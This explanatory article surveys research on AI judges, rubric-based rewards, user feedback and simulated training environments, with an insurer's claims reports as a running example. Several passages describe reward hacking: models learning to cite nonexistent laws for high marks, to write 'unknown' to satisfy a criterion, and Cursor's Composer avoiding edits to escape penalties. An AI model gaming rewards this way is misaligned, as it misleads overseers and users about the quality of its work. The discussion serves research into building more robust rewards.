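### A legal exam with the official answer

AI judges can still disagree with experts when they are given written criteria. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and draft a ruling. The official examining committee marked the models' papers by its usual standards, and the pass mark was 50 out of 100.

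GPT-4o then marked the same papers. Its prompt included eight criteria from the committee's documents, with the points available for each, and it received the correct legal analysis of the case.

| Paper written by | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (out of 30): committee | Use of legal provisions: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
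| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found citations to provisions that don't exist and to real ones that had no bearing on the case, but GPT-4o gave all three papers nearly full marks for the same criterion. GPT-4o's scores were much closer to the committee's on style and language, which carried only ten points. The committee remarked that GPT-4.1's paper looked professional at first glance.

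GPT-4o put two of the three pairs of papers in the same order as the committee, which gives a tau of 0.33. That is higher than Claude Opus 4.8's average in the clinical study, yet GPT-4o would have passed all three papers, which the committee failed by wide margins. With only three papers and one 2024 model as the judge, the experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

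### Applying criteria and choosing them

One explanation for the mixed results is that AI judges are good at applying criteria but worse at deciding which ones matter. This fits the high agreement in *PRBench* and *FinResearchBench II*, as well as the completeness study, where judges that wrote their own checklists for MedExpert scored 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. The clinical study supports it only weakly, because the physicians also had just five short questions to work from and often disagreed about the answers.

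These studies differ in subject, judge model and measure as well as in their criteria, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) tests this more directly by changing only the criteria. The same judges did worse with criteria they had written themselves than with human-written ones.

The Polish exam counts against the simple form of the explanation, because GPT-4o had the official criteria and still marked far too generously. But those criteria were broad. Deciding whether a ruling relies on the applicable law takes legal skill, whereas any careful reader can tell whether an answer mentions a particular section. Both results fit the narrower claim that AI judges do well when an expert has already turned the difficult judgement into a simple check.

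Graded scales cause trouble for a related reason. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several recent judges identical criteria for 5,003 individual checks, most on scales with several levels. On every set of graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Even so, on five of the six sets with several raters, the judges' weighted kappa with the human ratings was about as high as a single rater's, or higher.

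Essays by language learners were the exception. The judges' average weighted kappa with the human ratings was 0.18, compared with 0.50 for individual raters, and most judges marked too harshly. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that raters may follow conventions that aren't in the written criteria. For example, the description of a level might include "some errors" but not how many raters allow in practice.

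A model that also lacks such conventions can't supply them by rewording the criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of each rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of text summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with expert ratings did not measurably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount the researchers had set in advance. If a firm's judges agree more with one another after such an edit, the firm therefore can't assume that they also agree more with its specialists.

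Using criteria can even make graders worse at identifying the better answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality and had practising attorneys assess them. When the attorneys compared two answers directly, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91. When they scored answers against a rubric, it was only 0.15, and model graders showed the same pattern. Two graders can therefore agree on every rubric item and both fail to notice that one draft is better. However, the researchers created these differences in quality deliberately, and real drafts may differ in ways that a rubric captures better.

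### From agreement to training

A firm that wants to train on a judge's labels can't rely on an agreement score alone, because the score doesn't show which kinds of cases the judge and the experts disagree on. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs of medical answers. It agrees with doctors on 95% of 950 ordinary pairs, but on only 10% of 50 pairs in which one answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. Overall agreement is about 91%. A second doctor who makes random slips on 9% of all pairs would have the same score. But a model trained on the judge's labels would learn to leave out drug interactions, which the second doctor's labels would still teach it to mention.

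Adding more AI judges may not reveal such a gap. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident mistakes of Jev, a fast judge model that returns only probabilities. Ordinary language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Li and colleagues warn in their healthcare review that a judge from the same model family as the generator is likely to share its gaps in knowledge. The two may then agree because both lack the same knowledge, and only people or other outside evidence can expose this.

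Training also changes the answers a judge has to assess. PRBench's judges marked answers from models that had not been trained to score well with them. A model trained on GPT-4o's exam marks could learn to write polished rulings that cite laws that don't exist. A judge's agreement with experts may fall as training produces more of the answers it misjudges, and a test on a fixed set of answers can't measure that fall.

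Low agreement doesn't prove that training will fail, either. On chat and summaries, Lee and colleagues' less accurate reward models still trained language models about as well as more accurate ones. This is largely untested in medicine, since only three of the 49 studies in the healthcare review used a judge's scores to train a model. To test it, a hospital would have to train one model on a judge's labels and another on its doctors' labels, then have other doctors compare their answers without knowing which model wrote which.

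## Unwritten judgement and feedback from users

Some of what AI judges lack is in private documents that a model could read, but some isn't in any document. For example, at the insurer that wants a model to write claims reports, an experienced claims handler senses that a car-theft claim looks wrong but can't fully explain why. The insurer also wants every report to open with the recommended payment, although a report that ended with it would be just as correct. The policyholder phoned this morning to say that the police had found the car, and nobody has written that down yet.

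A model may be able to learn the handler's skill and the insurer's preference from records of past work, but those records can't contain the new fact from this morning's phone call.

### What past work can reveal

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Researchers call knowledge that is hard to put into words tacit knowledge. A model may still be able to learn it from experts' decisions, because those decisions reflect it even when the experts can't explain them.

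Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They gave GPT-4o 320 records of schoolchildren's mistakes, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to write out the steps in the experts' thinking. They compared this with a three-step guide that other researchers had written from interviews with four expert tutors.

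GPT-4o then used each set of steps to reply to 122 mistakes from outside those records. Replies based on the steps inferred from the records scored 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale than replies based on the experts' guide. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the records did no better than the guide, so the advantage came from the records. Cho and colleagues also gave the steps to people who had never tutored mathematics. Without guidance, these novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The experts' guide narrowed the gap to 0.43 points, and the inferred steps closed it.

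However, GPT-4o also scored the replies, and the clearest advantage was in how caring they sounded. The inferred steps had no statistically significant advantage over the guide on usefulness in either test. GPT-4o's replies written with the inferred steps outscored the experts' replies, but this may reflect a bias toward encouraging language more than better teaching, and nobody measured whether the children learned more.

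Some evidence also comes from a workplace. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15%. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster and slightly worse. One would expect this if the assistant had passed on the best agents' methods, but an earlier version of *Generative AI at Work* calls the evidence for that only "suggestive". An assistant could also help beginners by finding standard answers faster.

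The insurer could test whether a model had learned the claims handler's skill by holding back a year of claims and having the model predict which ones the handler sent for investigation. If it had learned the skill, it should do better than a model given only the handler's stated rules. The insurer should also compare the predictions with what investigators found, since a model can copy a handler's prejudices as easily as the skill. The files must contain whatever the handler reacts to. If the handler notices a long pause on the phone but the file holds only typed notes, no model can learn to use that pause.

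Preferences are easier to infer because they recur. If staff moved the payment to the top of 200 reports, a model can find the pattern, and a manager can confirm it in one sentence. One way to test this is to show the model pairs of equally correct reports and ask which version the insurer chose. The test should also include, as a comparison, a general model that hasn't seen the insurer's records, because the insurer may share most companies' preferences.

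Past records supply only probabilities for new facts. They may show that the police recover four in ten stolen cars, but not whether the police have found a particular car. The insurer can still test whether the model asks about the car or leaves a gap instead of inventing an answer. People who edit AI drafts often have to supply such facts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-written text to suit their own style, but also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One edit changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call".

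### Whether users' feedback tells a model anything new

Users supply all of this when they complain about an answer, but their complaints would add little if a model could find the same faults by rereading its own work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether it could in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026).

The feedback came from real English conversations between people and chatbots. One model found the messages in which users corrected or questioned an answer. Another kept only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question. It would reject, for example, a complaint from somebody who asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards said it should be vegan. This filter kept 47.9% of the feedback. A person reviewed 165 of its decisions and marked 86% correct.

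A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised 1,000 answers twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the user's issue. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one.

| Result on real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
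|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback, all pairs | 32.5% | 35% |
| The same, where only that revision resolved the issue | 34% | 54% |

The last row matters most for training. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed Gemini's answer, the judge preferred the other revision in 63% of cases. Training on those labels would reward answers that still contain the fault the user complained about.

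These figures are uncertain because the judge's verdicts on whether an issue was resolved agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24 on 63 cases). If some verdicts were wrong, some pairs in the last row don't belong there. The judge also counted an issue as resolved if the revision dealt with the complaint, which favours a revision written with knowledge of the complaint, even if the user was mistaken.

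Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew what was wrong with each answer. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, including software, mathematics and logic problems. Gemini 3 Flash turned these into 2,000 faulty answers by planting one error in each. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, it removed the words that limited a database command to deleting inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint explaining how to fix each error. Human annotators checked a sample of 64 faulty answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong. Agreement on whether a revision had fixed the error was much higher this time, with a kappa of 0.81.

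Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen fixed fewer than half without feedback and about 80% with it. (The paper gives Qwen's improvement as 42.7% to 77.9% in one place and 49.2% to 80.8% in another.) Vaguer feedback helped less. In a smaller test, naming the problem but not the solution raised Gemini's rate to 92.8% and Qwen's to 66%, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised them to 89.7% and 60%.

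When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, the judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of cases for Gemini and 80.8% for Qwen. The judge may have done better on Qwen's revisions partly because it could easily see errors that Qwen, the smaller model, could not fix alone. To check this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one was right. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed by itself, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback. An AI judge is a poor way to measure the value of feedback because it is less reliable on the errors for which models need feedback most.

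The planted-error experiment shows the value of correct information, but not how often real users provide it. The model that planted each error also wrote the complaint, so the complaint was nearly always right. The large model gained much less than the small one, and the need for this help may keep shrinking as models improve. The need is less likely to shrink for preferences and new facts, which a model can't discover by reasoning harder about its answer.

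The filter may also have removed the feedback an organisation most wants. A request for vegan pasta is a poor guide to what other chatbot users want, but if every manager at the insurer wants the payment first, that preference is worth teaching to the insurer's model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model on the feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) did train models on user feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, with mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting afresh, and trained small models on the rewrites. With conversations from WildChat, a public collection, using the complaints raised Vicuna-7B's score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On longer, more detailed questions, it lowered Vicuna-7B's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral-7B's from 51.7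 to 31.8.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such disappointing results to biased judges. That is a good explanation where Liu and colleagues directly compared two rewrites of the same answer. It is less convincing for the drop in performance on longer questions, because the trained models were answering new questions, so there was no earlier complaint for the judge to overlook. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught models to guess at unstated wishes, which makes answers worse when a request is already precise. It is still unclear whether ordinary chat feedback improves a trained model.

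### Collecting feedback during work

Staff already accept, reject and edit a model's work, so an organisation can collect feedback without asking them to label anything. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple version for programmers. If the programmer presses Tab to accept suggested code, the editor records an acceptance. It records a rejection if the programmer types something else or does nothing for 10 seconds, even when the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone.

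Edits contain more information because they show what the user wanted instead. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a model compares its draft email with the version the user edited and writes a short note about the change, for example that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks". The model ignores changes to content such as dates, which helps keep a fact about one email from becoming a rule for all of them.

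Marking passages in an answer is a form of feedback between simply rejecting the answer and fully editing it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to tick reasons, such as "too wordy" or factually wrong. The annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked across 277 answers. Llama then rewrote these passages one at a time, from the start of each answer to the end. Each rewrite produced a preference pair, with the new version preferred to the previous one.

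Annotators took 455 seconds to mark and rank two answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took just to rank them. In human judges' comparisons, a model trained on the rewrites earned an Elo rating of 1634, and one trained on ordinary rankings earned 1465. That gap means the first model should win about 73% of comparisons with the second, though the margin of error is wide, from about 51% to 81%.

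CH-Wang and colleagues kept most of this advantage when they used only 277 of the rewrites, so the method did not depend on having more pairs. The result supports asking people for more specific feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback had to come from people, because they did not test whether a model could mark the passages just as well.

### A product trained on acceptances and rejections

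Cursor's coding software has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor released a version trained on whether users accepted its suggestions, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

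0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which has an expected reward of 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which has an expected reward of −0.15. Training also teaches the model to show nothing when it lacks the information to make a useful suggestion. Jackson and colleagues point out that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning sometimes couldn't predict what a user would do next.

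Cursor deployed each updated model, collected new reactions and was ready for the next training step within two hours. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the benefit came from sparing programmers suggestions they didn't want.

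Acceptance can also be a misleading target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that training Copilot for a high acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted code stays in the final program.

Cursor later trained Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in a test on users, its edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. But Composer also learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They still preferred real users to simulated ones, because they found people much harder to simulate than computers.

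### Praise, politeness and what users can see

Users may reward a wrong answer because it pleases them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat model in public use, describes tests of many user signals. The developers kept two for selecting training answers: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation. A flattering answer could score well on both. More seriously, Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot for complying with harmful requests.

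Even sincere politeness can mislead a model. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a very small model practised online shopping for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. In one experiment, three of five runs collapsed on the first night, each after training on one to three failures for which the user had politely thanked the model. For two weeks, a stricter filter that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes.

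That filter couldn't help when users didn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had made the change they asked for, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. The users were simulated and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger systems. The same problem arises in specialist work, since a policyholder can tell whether a letter is polite but often can't tell whether it states the cover correctly. The insurer should give a policyholder's thanks little weight and rely more on corrections from claims staff.

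### Disagreement and scarce feedback

Experts often disagree about quality, and their feedback on details may overlap even less. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed moderately on which of two answers was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which passages to mark. Different marks don't necessarily conflict, because two editors can notice different faults and each accept the other's corrections. The insurer can settle a disagreement about preference by choosing a house rule. Disagreement about whether a claim is fraudulent is harder to settle, because the insurer needs the result of an investigation more than another opinion.

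Separating corrections from preferences before training also helps. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, had a model split users' messages into parts. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts were corrections that any valid answer needed, 43% were optional preferences and 38% gave no usable direction. Their method trains the corrections into the model's normal behaviour and trains a separate component to decide when a preference applies. Training both kinds of feedback into the normal behaviour lowered one model's average score on a benchmark from 53.2 to 51.1.

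The scarcity of user feedback is a more serious objection for most organisations. An insurer whose 200 claims handlers each respond to 10 drafts a day would need 200,000 working days to collect 400 million responses, the number of requests Cursor Tab handles in a day. Kongsilp's stricter filter also left few examples to learn from. The four runs that had done well for two weeks scored between 9 and 22 out of 100 by day 60, compared with 62 for training on true outcomes.

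The gains from 277 marked answers suggest that more detailed feedback partly makes up for having few examples. But studies with simulated users probably make usable feedback look too easy to get. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% with real ones.

### Using memory or instructions instead of retraining

An organisation may not need to train a model on feedback. Cho and colleagues improved GPT-4o's replies by putting the inferred steps in its prompt. The insurer could likewise add "open with the recommended payment" to its instructions and store the news about the stolen car in the claim file. Training would be a poor way to teach the model about the car, because the news concerns one claim and may soon be out of date.

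Memory doesn't always work as well for habits that should carry over to new tasks. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 without any feedback, about 49 when it could search past conversations, and between 43.0 and 47.5 with four more elaborate memory systems. Their training method raised the score to 55.9, but ordinary retraining didn't improve it. Direct preference optimisation scored 47.8 and imitation of improved answers 48.6.

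These were small models working on varied tasks, where an old conversation may have little to do with the next request. A leading model that writes the same kind of claims report every day should make better use of written instructions. The insurer would do well to try instructions first and reserve training for skills that its staff can demonstrate but can't put into words. Even if it never retrains the model, its staff still have to correct the reports and pass on what they learn from policyholders.

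## Experts who write the criteria instead of ranking answers

An insurer's claims staff can correct a model's reports one at a time. They can also write a rubric that sets out what a good report must contain, and have a judge model check every draft against it. The judge can use the rubric to score any number of later drafts of the same report, whereas a claims handler who ranks two drafts settles only that comparison.

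### How a rubric becomes a reward

Training on a rubric has four steps:

1. An expert or a model writes a list of criteria for one task and gives each a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
4. A program turns the marks into a reward for reinforcement learning.

The usual formula is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

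Suppose a policyholder claims for a stolen car worth $9,000. The policy has a $500 excess, the part of any loss that the policyholder pays, so the correct payment is $8,500. The insurer's staff write five criteria, and the model writes two reports.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts the $500 excess and recommends $8,500 | 8 | Met | Not met |
| States whether the police have found the car, or that this is unknown | 4 | Met | Met |
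| Cites evidence that the policyholder owned the car | 3 | Met | Met |
| Lists the documents still missing from the file | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Opens with the recommended payment | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | 20 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

The average reward is 0.675. If the algorithm subtracts this from each reward, report A gets an advantage of 0.075 and report B gets −0.075. Training therefore makes reports like A more likely, although B meets more of the criteria. With equal weights, B would score 0.8 and A 0.6, so training would favour B, which overpays by $500.

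A handler who ranked the two reports might also have chosen A, but that label would count against everything in B, including its better opening. A report that combines A's payment with B's layout scores 1 under the rubric, so training can reward an answer that is better than either draft.

As with PRBench's criteria, the judge model needs little specialist knowledge to apply this list because the staff have already decided what matters. A verifiable reward is the simplest form of this method, a rubric with one criterion that a program can check.

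### Gains in medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training at Scale AI. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. Given the reference answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending about 150 units and four for explaining why to start with a partial dose. Any judge can check whether an answer recommends 150 units. But that figure comes from the reference answer, so if it were wrong, training would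 reward the wrong dose.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 16 attempts at each question, which GPT-4o-mini judged. In their best version, they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of adding up fixed weights. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores from a judge with no rubric.

In relative terms, the rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Because the science test has fixed answers, the gain there suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy a judge with a checklist.

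Rubrics written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise. Weights mattered less than the insurance example might suggest. In a further test on HealthBench, removing the importance labels from model-written rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Either the model assigned poor weights or the judge already weighted the criteria well without labels.

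### Physician-written and model-written rubrics compared

HealthBench already had rubrics written by physicians, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare training on those with training on model-written rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 conversations and tested on 1,000 others, always using the physicians' criteria to score the tests.

| Training method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
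| Judge's overall score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with the reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics with reference answers did about as well as the physicians' own, even though the test used physicians' criteria. The model-written rubrics scored 1.1 points higher, but that lead means little, since what appears to be the same method scored 37.2% in the test of weights.

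Experts had contributed to the reference answers, so this result doesn't show that they were unnecessary. A reference answer raised the score by about eight points when the judge had no rubric, and by about four when it had one. Experts can therefore put their knowledge into an answer and leave a model to turn that answer into criteria.

Turning expert answers into criteria also worked much better than imitating them, which produced the lowest score in the table. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) later found that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly under its own physician-written rubrics. An answer can contain the right facts but be incomplete or poorly presented, so a rubric can pick out those facts and add requirements that the answer fails to meet.

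When models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score depended on the model. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics, while rubrics from five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Gunjal and colleagues call expert guidance "crucial", but GPT-4o's result suggests that stronger models may need less of it for general medical questions. Models newer than GPT-4o might close the remaining gap.

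General medicine is a favourable case because public textbooks cover so much of it. An insurer would still have to supply its own internal rules.

### How close automatic rubrics come to expert ones

Tkachenko and colleagues work for Handshake AI, a company that sells training data. Their method, Rubricon, tries to improve model-written rubrics without any new human labels. It starts with five draft rubrics and two sets of sample answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. A judge marks the samples against every criterion, and Rubricon calculates

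edge = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

If the strong model's answers meet a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model's meet it 30% of the time, the edge is 0.5. If both always meet it, the edge is zero and the criterion can't separate them. Rubricon keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge, then looks for missing criteria in the other drafts, in the task's instructions and in deliberately flawed answers. It also has a model write an answer that meets the whole rubric and asks another model what that answer still lacks. Finally, it removes criteria that favour the weak model by more than ten points or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

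The researchers tested the results on finance, law, medicine, consulting, physics and everyday consumer tasks. For each task, they scored answers from eight models with the automatic rubric and with an expert-written one, then compared the two rankings. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, runs on the same scale as Kendall's tau. If d is the difference between an answer's two positions and there are no ties, then for n answers

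correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Rubricon's average correlation was 0.428, against 0.393 for the next best method. With eight answers, a correlation of 0.428 means that an answer's place in the rubric-based ranking typically differed from its place in the experts' ranking by about 2.5. That is less than a tenth of a place better than the next best method. Random ordering would give a difference of about 3.2 places, so the automatic rubrics were still far from reproducing the experts' rankings.

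The low correlation may exaggerate the problem. Some of the eight answers were probably close in quality, and two experts who wrote separate rubrics wouldn't produce identical rankings either. But Rubricon had some expert help. It received experts' step-by-step reasoning for the law and finance tasks in PRBench, where its correlation was highest (0.516), and human-written example answers for HealthBench.

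A rubric can be useful for training even if it doesn't rank answers as an expert would, as Lee and colleagues' less accurate reward models were. On HealthBench, where Rubricon's correlation was only 0.388, Tkachenko and colleagues used its rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 conversations. On 500 other conversations, scored with physicians' criteria, the trained model scored 20.5% higher than before training and 4.5% higher than with the next best automatic method. They didn't train a model on the physicians' rubrics, so their experiment can't show how much performance was lost by using automatic ones.

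They recommend that experts always review automatically generated rubrics, and expect this to take far less time than writing them from scratch. Handshake sells expert work and would benefit from producing it more cheaply, so it has a commercial interest in both parts of this advice. The advice is still sensible where mistakes have serious consequences. A claims manager can probably correct 25 draft criteria faster than write them, but may not notice that one is missing.

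### Exploiting gaps in a rubric

A model in training learns to produce whatever earns a high reward, including answers that meet the wording of a criterion but defeat its purpose. For example, one criterion in the insurer's rubric requires the report to state whether the police have found the car, or that this is unknown. A report can always meet it by saying "unknown", even when the file contains a police letter announcing the recovery. If the judge sees only the report, the model can learn to write "unknown" routinely.

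*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common faults in model-written rubrics. One is a missing criterion. If a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The other is a vague criterion. If a rubric requires a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain, a wrong definition passes.

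Their method, RubricArmor, searches for these faults before training starts. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the answer passes, a second model checks whether it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor's and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing the rubric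 against answers written to defeat it.

They then trained three small Qwen models on rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chatbot requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one chat test, it raised the weakest model's length-corrected win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 18.2% for directly written rubrics and 22.8% for the best competing method. The strongest model's win rate rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%. GPT-4.1 judged these tests, and none of them compared RubricArmor with human-written rubrics.

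For specialist work, the main limitation is that a model can't recognise a defect when a report breaks a house rule the model hasn't been given. The insurer could have its staff look for faults in the highest-scoring reports. That would be a better use of their time than ranking random drafts, because each fault they find can become a criterion that applies to every later report.

### Practising in simulated workplaces

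A rubric for a written report doesn't cover the rest of a claims handler's work, such as searching the policy system, requesting documents and entering the payment. To train a model on this work, a developer can build a simulated work environment, a copy of the software in which the model can act without affecting real customers. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which may be a judge model with a rubric or a program that checks whether the model entered a payment of $8,500.

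Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg financial terminal. In the Excel copy, a model might have to summarise revenue by region in a table, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

These tasks can take a lot of human work to build. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) describes how engineers made fault-finding tasks for a software test that Mercor produced with the AI coding company Cognition. For each task, they wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system records and hid 10 to 20 lines of fault symptoms among them. They also set up chat messages, monitoring tools and a reference repair. The model must find and fix the fault, and tests or scoring rules determine whether it has succeeded.

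Experts put their work into building the task, which a model can then attempt many times. Suppose an expert-built task costs $1,000 and a model attempts it 128 times. Each scored attempt then costs about $8, before computing costs. If a lawyer scored each attempt at $50, the same feedback would cost $6,400 in total. This supports Wissner-Gross's case for building practice environments instead of rating answers.

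### Mechanize's case against contractor labelling

In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) make a stronger version of this argument. They write for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. They argue that low-paid contractors could supply the labels for early chatbots because those models had only basics to learn. Current models, they say, struggle with long projects, such as keeping a large computer system secure and reliable, and experts' unwritten knowledge is now the bottleneck.

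They therefore agree with Fitzpatrick that expertise matters, but disagree about how to collect it. They want full-time specialists to spend months designing environments that cover a whole job. They argue that even skilled contractors can't do this if they work only occasionally and lack context. They also think fixed datasets lose their value faster than environments, which can keep presenting useful challenges as models improve.

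The argument is strongest where a task has delayed consequences. A contractor who rates code may approve it because it works today. An environment can run the code for a simulated month, add more users and disable a server, then check whether the system still works. The expert doesn't have to describe every part of good engineering, because the simulation exposes many bad decisions.

This seems harder to do for law. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple scoring script can't determine whether an AI would be an effective lawyer. A simulated court would need a simulated judge, and the training would be only as good as that judge's decisions. The insurer could grade the model against the results of old investigations, but those cover only the claims that somebody chose to investigate.

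Mechanize also has an interest in the conclusion, since it would gain if developers moved money from contractors to environments. So far the two businesses have overlapped more than its argument suggests. Barber and Denain report that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which mainly sold human-labelled data, now sell environments too. One founder told them that customers value these companies because they can staff a large project quickly. Managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them.

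### What developers buy

Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. Prices vary widely, but their interviews and published reports give a rough picture.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
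| A supplier's contract for three months | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Computing costs help explain why developers pay so much for good tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task. A developer who buys a $200 task instead of a $2,000 one saves $1,800, but may waste the $2,400 if the cheaper task has a faulty grader. Human work can therefore be worth buying even when a model could produce a similar task for a few dollars.

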